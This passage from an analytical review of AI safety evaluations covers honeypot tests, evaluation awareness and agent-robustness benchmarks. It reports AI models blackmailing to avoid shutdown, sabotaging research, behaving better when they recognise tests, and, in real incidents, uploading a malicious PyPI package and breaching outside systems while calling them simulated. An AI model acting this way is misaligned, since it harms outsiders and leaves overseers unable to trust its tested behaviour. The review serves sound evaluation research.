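| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

For the first set of examples, the model responded to dilemmas that closely resembled the honeypots, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't misbehave. Training on these helped surprisingly little. For the second set, they gave the model extra instructions as it generated responses, for example to oppose deception and to think carefully about the role of AI agents, then removed the instructions before training. The resulting transcripts contained more explicit ethical reasoning,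 and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reasons. The first set was selected from responses the model already produced without help, so the model may have had little to learn from them. The extra instructions could also have improved the responses in other ways. A control with equally careful responses that state no reasons would help separate these explanations.

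The advice data raise the same issue. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the rate with no added training. Practice in giving ethical advice evidently did little unless the advice was good. (The introduction to the post puts the rate after the full training at zero, but the later figures imply about 1%.)

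### How far the training was from the test

The advice data differ from the honeypots in several ways:

| | Advice data | Honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the dilemma | The user | The model |
| Format | A chat without tools | A task with tools |
| What the model does | Gives advice | Acts |
| Example | A copyright dispute over AI-generated content | Blackmail to avoid a shutdown |

The advice data and the honeypots are closer in theme. In the advice data, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or undermining oversight, and in the honeypots the model faces much the same temptation. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer across format and role, but weaker evidence of transfer to unrelated moral questions.

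Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers many kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots had not reduced misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The two models had about the same honeypot score, so a developer who had looked only at the honeypots could not have told which kind of training generalised better.

This also affects how to read published scores. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards has had a perfect score. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

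In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though the name should make no difference to whether sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model reads the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AI systems behave in fiction. Its good conduct depended partly on a name, rather like the tool choices of OpenAgent's SFT agent.

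When the researchers made chat exercises in refusing harmful requests more varied, by adding tool descriptions the task didn't need and a wider range of instructions, the model improved slightly faster on the honeypots. Liu, Guan and colleagues found a similar benefit for their agents' skills when they added irrelevant content to training environments.

### Testing adherence to a constitution

Testers can compare a model's conduct with a published statement of values. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, neither of which mentioned the honeypots used to test them. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, models that behaved better at the start of later RL continued to behave better than the others throughout it.

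They also tested how well the models knew the constitution. Some questions checked factual recall and whether a model invented content, while others were open-ended questions about values and beliefs. Models trained on documents learned the facts better than models trained on chats with the same content, but the difference was less clear on the open-ended questions.

A model could do well on recall by memorising the text without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore compared many experimental models and found that those with better recall also gave better open-ended answers and did better on the blackmail test. They take this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the content. However, the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The evidence would be stronger if, among models with equal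 recall, those whose training explained the constitution behaved better than those whose training only stated it.

The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, a direct sign of incomplete internalisation. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why questionnaires may not predict conduct

The easiest way to test a model's values is to ask about them. A typical questionnaire describes a situation and asks the model what is right or what it would do. In one item, a babysitter must choose between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

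*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind drawing conclusions about agents from questionnaire answers. The first, which the paper calls scaffold-generalisation, is that a model's answers match what it does once the software around it (the "scaffold") gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. The second, situation-generalisation, is that its behaviour in the tested situations holds across the relevant real ones.

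They focus on the first assumption and illustrate it with an AI system that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. In the agent version, the same news appears in a cheerful email about a software update, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody mentions copying or asks a question. The agent has to notice what matters, and it can do far more than answer yes or no. It also acts over many steps, with feedback after each one, and the scaffold prompts it to plan and remember. The two versions differ in inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing.

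Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite shows only that scaffolds make models more capable. For example, one scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. The studies of harmful requests are more relevant to values. Models that usually refused such requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary.

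Anthropic reports in its assessment that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical but later found reasons to take part in it during a simulated business task.

Answers to questionnaires can still carry some information about conduct, at least among closely related models. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that gave better answers to open-ended questions also blackmailed less. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also doubt that training on chats will make agents behave well. Ordinary chat training failed to do this for the Claude 4 models, but training on 3 million tokens of chats containing good advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots. Transfer from chats to agents seems to depend heavily on what the chats contain.

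Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose a way to check whether any safety test measures what it should. Testers deliberately train models to misbehave, then see whether the test detects them across several scaffolds and situations. A questionnaire that detected these models would deserve more trust.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a realistic agent test can mislead if the model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested. This belief, whether right or wrong, is called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes having this belief from stating it and from acting on it, and only acting on it biases the result.

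Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition inside six open models. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two gives a direction v̂, scaled to length 1. For a new prompt x, the score is

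s(x) = a(x) · v̂,

where a(x) is the activation at the end of the prompt. A low score means that the model's internal state resembles the one it has when told about an evaluator.

Heidari and colleagues then compared real users' conversations with prompts from an honesty benchmark. Given one random prompt from each group, the score identified the benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time at the best layer of each of the six models, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this may be due to format, since benchmark questions look different from ordinary chats. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of 37 open models which found that models' detection of tests largely tracks the benchmark's format.

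The models seldom mentioned being tested. Another language model rated their responses from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation), and at least 93.9% of each model's responses got 0. Whether a model mentioned a test was only weakly related to its internal score on that prompt, and for most models the correlation was no higher than for a random direction. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

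The rate of mentions is uncertain. When the same judge rated responses from two of the models from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero, mostly near the top of the scale. On the four-point scale, only about 3% to 6% had scored above zero. The correlation is weak on both scales, but the choice of scale clearly affects how often models seem to mention a test, although Heidari and colleagues write that it makes little difference.

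Other 2026 studies also found few mentions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost none in most open models on scenarios like those Kutasov and colleagues used. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found an extremely low rate in leading models, but only part of the reasoning was visible for most of them.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

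The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they mention a test. Heidari and colleagues review one study of open reasoning models in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. Another study found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one benchmark. Bharadwaj summarises the second study, by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, as showing that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

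The problem also affects research on training models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims through covert actions. Heidari and colleagues report that Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed whether models reasoned about being evaluated, and found that this reasoning reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement after anti-scheming training may therefore come from models recognising the tests. To find out how much, researchers would have to measure the improvement separately in situations the models take to be real.

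In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams created a case where the right answer was known by training models to add type hints, which are harmless labels in computer code, more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in the apparent tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

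Developers and testers already take the problem seriously. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

### Real systems that models called a simulation

In several 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and did real harm while describing their surroundings as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The September assessment added a fourth incident. The four incidents comprise seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found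 no other cases as severe. The models ran without the safeguards that protect released versions.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

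Before doing this, Mythos 5 had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay". The model stated an appropriate value, but in the same passage it reasoned that the value didn't apply because the internet it could reach was probably simulated.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim as too strong in the September assessment. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

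That comparison probably overstates the bias. The original model's prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to suspect a simulation, and the separate copies didn't have that statement. The copies were also answering a direct question, whereas the original model often didn't discuss the matter. But the evidence kept accumulating over more than 1,800 actions, and the original model never tested its theory systematically.

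### Explicit rules and ambiguous evidence

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of runs in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. When an added line stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

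Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had found a real company's website, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. The table shows how often it continued to act against the site after Anthropic added new information.

| Information added | Any action | Changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
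| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

None of the original prompts specified which systems the models could attack, so the models had no rule to follow. They had to rely on a general principle, such as not harming outsiders, and they didn't act on it. When Anthropic added an explicit prohibition, Opus 4.7 obeyed it.

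Even an explicit rule became less effective as Mythos 5 continued to work. A reminder to interact only with systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read. The rate fell to 55% with one turn in between and to 40% with three. A test that states a rule and checks only the next action would miss this decline.

The exact rates need some caution because the edited runs started partway through the original transcripts. Where a model had already misbehaved by that point, some of its later behaviour may simply have continued what it was already doing.

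### The limits of a simulated replication

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, in which an automated auditor tries to get the model to misbehave. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem to behave better, although the rates depend on how hard the auditor tries.

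In every harmful run, the models had said that at least part of the situation was fake, and they were right, because all of it was simulated. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that would cause harm only in a simulation from one that would also mistake the real world for a simulation and cause harm there. A more realistic simulation would help, but making one realistic enough is hard, and Anthropic can't let a model attack real systems as a test.

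In another simulation, none of the eight production models carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs, showing that the test could detect misconduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend this kind of check.

Training offers a partial explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic had prepared exercises in respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further with a larger set of these exercises. They scored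 how far each version reasoned its way around evidence or prohibitions, from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with more exercises 2.8. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out.

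## Tracing failures and checking that the levels are separate

When an agent gives a wrong answer, its developer has to decide whether to fix the tool descriptions, the training data or the handling of errors. Knowing which part of the task the testers changed helps, but the failure can appear in a different part. For example, a distracting sentence in a request may lead the agent to choose the wrong tool, and the first visible sign may be an odd result two steps later.

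### From a wrong answer to the first failed stage

*ToolRobustBench*, from August 2026, describes a benchmark for finding what went wrong first when an agent fails. Each task needs one call to one of 16 simulated tools. The benchmark alters one of four parts of the task, at three levels of severity. The table gives the average success of seven models.

| Part altered | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
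| None | | 0.979 |
| Tool list (interface) | Two tools get similar descriptions | 0.918 |
| Request (intent) | The user adds a distracting detail | 0.773 |
| Execution (runtime) | The tool times out after a partial reply | 0.688 |
| Returned result (observation) | A field is missing | 0.455 |

The benchmark divides a tool call into five stages: choosing a tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments, interpreting the result, and completing the whole task. To locate a failure, a program goes through a fixed list of checks. It checks whether the agent made a call and used a valid format, whether the tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are present and have the right values, and whether the execution or the final decision succeeded.

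These checks identify the visible error. The program then looks up which errors the alteration should cause directly and which may follow from those. If the visible error is of the second kind, the program traces it back to the earliest stage that could have produced it. The judgement does not use a language model.

In one task, a user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The right tool is `calculate_route`, but `estimate_travel_time` takes the same three arguments. Suppose the test makes the two tools' descriptions more alike and the agent calls `estimate_travel_time`. The call is well formed and its arguments are correct, but the agent doesn't get the route. The checks fail at the choice of tool, so the developer should clarify the descriptions rather than train the agent to fill in arguments.

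A harder case is an agent that picks the wrong tool and then fills in arguments to suit it. The visible error is supposed to be a wrong argument, which the program traces back to the choice of tool. It is unclear how a wrong argument could be the visible error, because if the first failed check supplies the label, the program records a wrong tool before it checks the arguments.

### What the traced errors reveal

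Altered results were the hardest condition for every model, and none reached 0.60. The alteration explains only part of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop, because the model completed 92.7% of clean tasks overall but only 75.0% of the clean tasks paired with altered results.

With altered requests, the program traced 89.9% of failures to the choice of tool, even though a vague or distracting request might seem more likely to cause wrong arguments. With altered results, it classed 91.7% of failures as "incorrect argument", although the agent had already made its call by then. The label also covers wrong values the agent recovers from a damaged result, so a developer who read only the label would work on the wrong stage.

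The figures for runtime changes don't fit the paper's explanation. The visible error differed from the traced one in 63.8% of these failures, supposedly because errors from earlier stages appeared late. But after tracing, the program classed 97.6% of the same failures as runtime failures. Earlier stages can therefore account for at most 2.4%, so in most cases the program must have replaced another label with "runtime failure".

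The method also relies on knowing what the testers changed, since that determines which errors the program counts as expected. A developer with a failed run from ordinary use doesn't have this information. Between 89% and 99% of traced errors were of the expected kind, but the tracing rules may have produced some of this agreement.

### Whether fixing the traced stage helps

The benchmark's designers checked whether correcting the output at the traced stage would have rescued the task in 98 failures. It would have in 71 of them (72%), but 70 of the 98 are a weak test of the tracing. In 48, only one thing was wrong, so correcting it was bound to work. In another 22, several unrelated things were wrong, and correcting one was never enough. The remaining 28 are a real test because the program had traced a later symptom to an earlier stage. Correcting that stage would have rescued 23 of them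 (82%), which is encouraging for such a small sample.

The designers also tried two fixes on GPT-5.4-mini, each on 30 tasks. For altered requests, where the tracing pointed to the choice of tool, they told the model to reason step by step about the arguments. It completed 21 tasks both with and without this instruction. For altered tool names, they put a recognisable alias next to each name, and the number of completed tasks rose from 21 to 30.

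Both results fit the diagnosis, but the alias largely undoes the alteration, so it would probably have helped even if the diagnosis were wrong. Thirty tasks are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from reasoning about arguments. A more convincing test would be to help the model choose tools in the tasks with altered requests, where the diagnosis predicts an improvement.

### Finding the faulty step in a longer run

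When a longer run fails, many steps could have caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests a step directly by replacing it, running everything after it again and checking whether the outcome changes. This produced working minimal repairs for 42.7% of failed runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent choose a step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Success after a repair doesn't prove that the replaced step was at fault, because the original action might also have succeeded on a second attempt. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, therefore define the gain from a repair as

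gain = P(success after the new action) − P(success after the original action),

where the same agent carries out the rest of the task in both cases. They found that the gain depends heavily on which agent that is. In one failed run in a simulated household, the best repair for Qwen2.5-7B was to go to the fridge at the very start. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the best repair was to go to the fridge at step 20, because it could already succeed from the start without help.

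Across 60 failures in that environment, choosing repairs well for the 7B model raised its probability of success by 0.71 compared with choosing at random. Choosing them by testing on the 14B model reduced that gain by 0.25, or about a third. The loss was larger, at 0.55 to 0.60, when the repairs were tested on fine-tuned successors of the 7B model. Having a language model choose repairs from the log alone lost 0.53 on a separate set of failures, which Liao and Liang had selected because some repair was known to help.

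OpenAgent's SFT and RL agents also started from the same model but were trained differently. A fault found in one agent's run is therefore poor evidence about the other, so testers would have to trace each agent's failures using that agent.

### Failures that no agent could avoid

Agents sometimes fail without taking a faulty step, because the task's answer can't be recovered. The hardest of ToolRobustBench's 14 kinds of change removes evidence from a tool's result, and models completed only 14.2% of tasks changed this way. A person checked 60 damaged results to judge whether the original answer could still be recovered.

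| Damage | Person could recover at least part of the answer | At least one of seven models succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

The paper's conclusion that the low scores are not due to systematically unrecoverable tasks is reasonable for light damage but wrong for heavy damage. With light damage, the person could recover something every time, and all seven models failed on more than half the tasks. With heavy damage, the person could recover nothing in 13 of 20 cases, and a model would have earned no credit for recovering part of an answer, so the low scores there come partly from the models' inability and partly from tasks that were impossible.

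The share of recoverable cases may be somewhat higher than 35%, because the person saw only the damaged result, while the models also had the request. For example, if a route has lost its starting point, the request still mentions the hotel. But the models solved only one of the 48 heavy cases between them, so there is little sign that the person missed many recoverable cases.

When the evidence really is gone, the agent should say so. OpenAgent's internalisation level would count this as a success, whereas ToolRobustBench counts it as a failure to interpret the result. Excluding changes that remove the evidence would raise the average for altered results from 0.455 to about 0.56. That would still be the lowest of the four averages, but the gap to runtime changes would shrink by almost half.

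### Two changes at once

ToolRobustBench also tests five pairs of changes together, such as offering two similar tools and returning a result that contains a competing answer. If the two changes cause failures independently, the combined score should be the product of the two single scores. The paper gives the average of the lower single scores and the average of both, so the average of the higher scores can be calculated. At medium severity, it is 2 × 0.754 − 0.621 = 0.887.

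| Severity | Lower single score | Higher single score | Product | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.621 | 0.887 | 0.55 | 0.448 |
| Heavy | 0.292 | 0.722 | 0.21 | 0.200 |

Two changes can push the combined score below the lower single score even if they don't interact, although the paper takes such a result as a sign that they do. For example, an agent that gets past one obstacle 80% of the time and an unrelated one 50% of the time will get past both only 40% of the time. The paper's combined score is about 10 points below the product of the single scores at medium severity and barely below it at heavy severity.

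This is only a rough test of independence. The single scores are averages over models and pairs, and the product of two averages can differ from the average of the products. Shared task difficulty could also hide interference between severe changes. If half the tasks were easy under both changes and the other half impossible under both, each single score and the combined score would be 0.5, but the product of the single scores would be 0.25. The designers also left out pairs that brought almost every model to zero, which makes combined changes look less harmful than they are.

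The largest extra losses came from adding a competing answer to the tool's result when the tools were already hard to tell apart or the request contradicted itself. An agent that is unsure what the user wants has less information for choosing between two results. *ToolRobustBench* also reports two exceptions in which the score with both problems was higher than the lower of the two single-problem scores, possibly because an explicit error made the situation easier to recognise.

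### Whether the levels form a ladder

The agents' scores don't follow the order in which Lv and colleagues present OpenAgent's levels, although that order suggests that an agent masters them one at a time. The RL agent retains 67% of its baseline with irrelevant text (level 1), 48% with reversed tools (level 3) and 96% in the new medical domain (level 4). The SFT agent retains 91%, 48% and 72% respectively. Irrelevant text is therefore harder than the new domain for the RL agent and easier for the SFT agent.

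Whether this counts against the scheme depends on what kind of order the levels are supposed to have.

| Order | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Higher levels test more abstract knowledge | A clear definition that lets independent judges sort the tests the same way |
| Difficulty | Agents lose more at higher levels | Losses from changes of comparable strength, for many agents |
| Dependence | The higher ability requires the lower one | Experiments that supply or remove the lower ability |

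Ranking the levels by depth is a way of classifying tests, so no score can refute it. OpenAgent's changes differ so much in strength that it is hard to use them to rank the levels by difficulty. Renaming one tool is a much smaller change than reversing a whole chain of tools, and a more drastic rewording could easily make level 1 the hardest.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts tasks on a common scale of difficulty. In its simplest form, an agent with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), and the results of many agents on many tasks determine θ and b. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the theory to coding benchmarks and estimates separate abilities for the language model and the software around it. OpenAgent has only three agents and their checkpoints, too few for a reliable scale.

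### A comparison with cognitive levels

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the order of its levels from psychology. Its benchmark, DRE-Bench, has 36 kinds of puzzle. In each, a model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. The four levels cover attributes such as size, spatial changes such as rotation, sequences such as sorting, and physical concepts such as gravity. The models tested are now old, but the pattern in their results is still informative.

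| Model | Attribute | Spatial | Sequential | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 62.8% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| o1-mini | 46.3% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 45.5% | 23.1% | 22.0% | 10.6% |

Yang and colleagues write that accuracy consistently declines as the level rises. This holds for o1 and o3-mini, but DeepSeek-R1 did better on spatial puzzles than on attributes, and o1-mini did better on sequences than on spatial puzzles. Accuracy varies even more within a level. On the spatial puzzles, o1 solved 93.1% of rotations and 6.7% of symmetries, so with more symmetry puzzles the spatial level would have looked harder than the sequential one. The averages therefore support a rough order of difficulty for this set of puzzles, but they don't establish that a model must be able to solve one level before it can solve the next.

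### Testing whether one ability depends on another

Schemes with levels often assume that higher levels depend on lower ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), for example, states that higher-order capabilities cannot emerge without lower-order ones. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter standard: one capability supports another only if the second uses representations or operations that belong to the first, not merely if the two occur together in a task.

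If an agent had to pass one test to be able to pass another, it would hardly ever fail the first and pass the second on the same question. OpenAgent's RL agent answered 773 medical questions correctly, but only 537 questions padded with irrelevant text. If the two sets correspond question by question, it got at least 236 questions right in the medical version and wrong in the padded version. Coping with irrelevant text is then evidently not a precondition for passing the medical domain test, which makes sense if the medical questions contain no such text.

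In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's final answer depends on its answers to preliminary steps. They broke ten complex tasks about images and videos into 46 smaller ones. Before asking a model for the final answer, they gave it correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the preliminary steps.

When models were given correct answers to the earlier steps, their average score on "cognitive" tasks rose from 0.41 to 0.72, so more than half of the apparent reasoning errors came from those steps. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of the errors remained. The step that most affected the final answer was seldom the one that models found hardest, so a developer who always repaired the weakest ability first could gain very little. In one task, giving models the answer to a single step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, although they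 did worse on a different step.

Even wrong preliminary answers improved performance on cognitive tasks in 10 of 12 models, so part of the benefit may come from seeing what kind of intermediate answer the task needs.

The models in this study answered questions without using tools, but the design would suit OpenAgent. Testers could give the agent a plain, correct summary of what each reversed tool takes and returns, but not the order in which to call them. If its score recovered, the agent had trouble reading the tool list; if not, it probably had trouble planning the new route.

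### Whether the levels measure separate abilities

Levels can be separate without forming a hierarchy. One way to test whether they are separate is to train an agent for one level and see whether its performance on the others changes. Lv and colleagues trained agents with a single kind of altered example, which allows this test. The table gives the loss relative to the baseline on a perception test (a familiar tool name with a forbidden use) and an interaction test (an error message that names a substitute).

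| Alterations in the training data | Loss, perception | Loss, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 45.3% |
| Unexpected feedback | 30.1% | 3.2% |
| Names and documentation | 14.9% | 34.2% |
| Fatal errors | 38.9% | 36.5% |

Each kind of practice helped most on the level it targeted and somewhat on the other. Practice with unexpected feedback almost eliminated the interaction loss and reduced the perception loss by 20 points. These results suggest that perception and interaction overlap. Only the fatal-error examples improved refusal much, which suggests that refusal is largely separate. Each result comes from a single training run, and the mismatch described earlier applies to the interaction figures.

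Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, provide evidence from larger models and more realistic work. They altered four parts of the input: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier and the tool descriptions. They altered each part in three ways, by removing something, adding irrelevant material or introducing an error, which gives 12 kinds of change. Different types of change to the same part tended to disrupt the same tasks, more than the same type of change to different parts did. This supports sorting tests by the part of the loop they affect. Each kind of change still affected its own set of tasks, so using only one test per part would miss many problems.

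The order of difficulty differed between the two settings. Changes to written procedures hurt performance most in tasks from banking, consulting and law, while missing information in the user's request hurt it most in a benchmark of everyday software. The ten models' robustness rankings were also almost unrelated across the two settings, though some of that may be noise, since each had 25 tasks.

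Factor analysis looks for a few underlying abilities that explain many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis that found three correlated factors, and another that tried to fit a set of capabilities chosen in advance and failed. *APTBench* (2025) finds that models' scores on general benchmarks before instruction training poorly predict their later scores as agents.

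Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which is enough to make their accuracy scores rise together, so a general factor in accuracy doesn't show that an agent's levels are inseparable. Losses under alteration can differ widely even between models of similar general capability. When Xu and colleagues altered their banking, consulting and law tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although the two are one point apart on a general index of capability. To test whether the levels are separate, a factor analysis would have to use retention at each level, for a hundred or more models.

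Comparing results question by question takes far fewer models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) does this with tasks about other people's false beliefs. Each task has one version where the model acts and one where it only answers a question. The paper calculates how much more likely a model is to fail the acting version if it failed the question version. If the same calculation were applied to two of OpenAgent's levels, a high value would suggest a shared weakness and a value near zero would suggest separate ones. OpenAgent's published data lacks the question-by-question results this calculation needs.

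## Deciding whether a drop in score shows memorisation

An agent that solves a task and then fails a slightly altered copy looks as if it had memorised the original. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The agent can solve the original task.
2. The altered task needs the same ability and nothing more.
3. The agent can't solve the altered task.
4. So its success on the original depended on the part that the testers changed.

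If the task doesn't require that part to stay the same, the behaviour counts as memorised. But the score may drop even if any one of the three premises is false.

| Premise | What may have happened instead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can solve the original | It was lucky | Run the original several times |
| The altered task needs the same ability | The change made the task harder | Give both versions to people, or to the model before training |
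| The altered task needs the same ability | The change contradicts something the agent had good reason to believe | Make the same change with a neutral word |
| The agent can't solve the altered task | Nobody can, because the change broke it | Run a known solution |
| The agent can't solve the altered task | It solved the task but used the wrong format | Score format and content separately |

Luck matters most when testers look only at the questions the agent got right the first time. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, altered or not. It solves about 80 of the originals, then fails the altered versions of about 16 of those, even though the changes had no effect. It also solves the altered versions of about 16 of the 20 it first missed, so its total score stays at about 80.

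It is easy to underestimate how hard a task is. In *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave computer science undergraduates some of their tasks with unfamiliar symbols. The students scored 97% on one task and 47% on a more complex one. They had no memorised notation to rely on and still did poorly on the harder task, so a model's low score on it is weak evidence of memorisation.

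A conflict with an earlier belief can look like extreme memorisation. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. When the puzzle stated that knights lie, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have associated knights with honesty, which they could have learned from ordinary language before they saw a puzzle. A control could state that "zorks" always lie, and if accuracy recovered, that would show that the word "knight" had caused the drop.

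### Signs that the old behaviour has returned

Testers can look for the memorised behaviour itself instead of ruling out every other explanation. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to do this. They used SFT to train models on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models with a prompt that asked for other commands, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. Finally, they scored the models again with the same new prompt, but accepted only the old commands.

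They did the same with the card game from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In one version of the test, jacks, queens and kings counted as 5 instead of 10. The table gives success rates for models trained on answers without written reasoning.

| Model and game | Original rule | New rule | New rule in the prompt, old rule in the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
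| Qwen, Sokoban | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama, Sokoban | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama, card game | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, card game | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

In Sokoban, both models still played well but ignored the new commands, which neither a harder task nor a lost skill can explain. Llama did the same in the card game. Qwen also lost more than half its score in the card game, but its answers almost never fitted the old rule, so its drop must have had another cause. This difference would not have been visible from the drop in score alone.

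A scorer could apply the same method to OpenAgent's test with a new discount factor by counting how many wrong answers match the result the old factor would give. Lv and colleagues published only the total number of right answers.

Errors that favour the most common training values are another sign of memorisation. Suppose an agent trains on two discount factors, 0.5 in 90% of the examples and 0.3 in the rest, and is then tested on a third. If its wrong answers mostly use 0.5, it is probably falling back on what it saw most often. If the arithmetic were just too hard, we would not expect its errors to favour 0.5.

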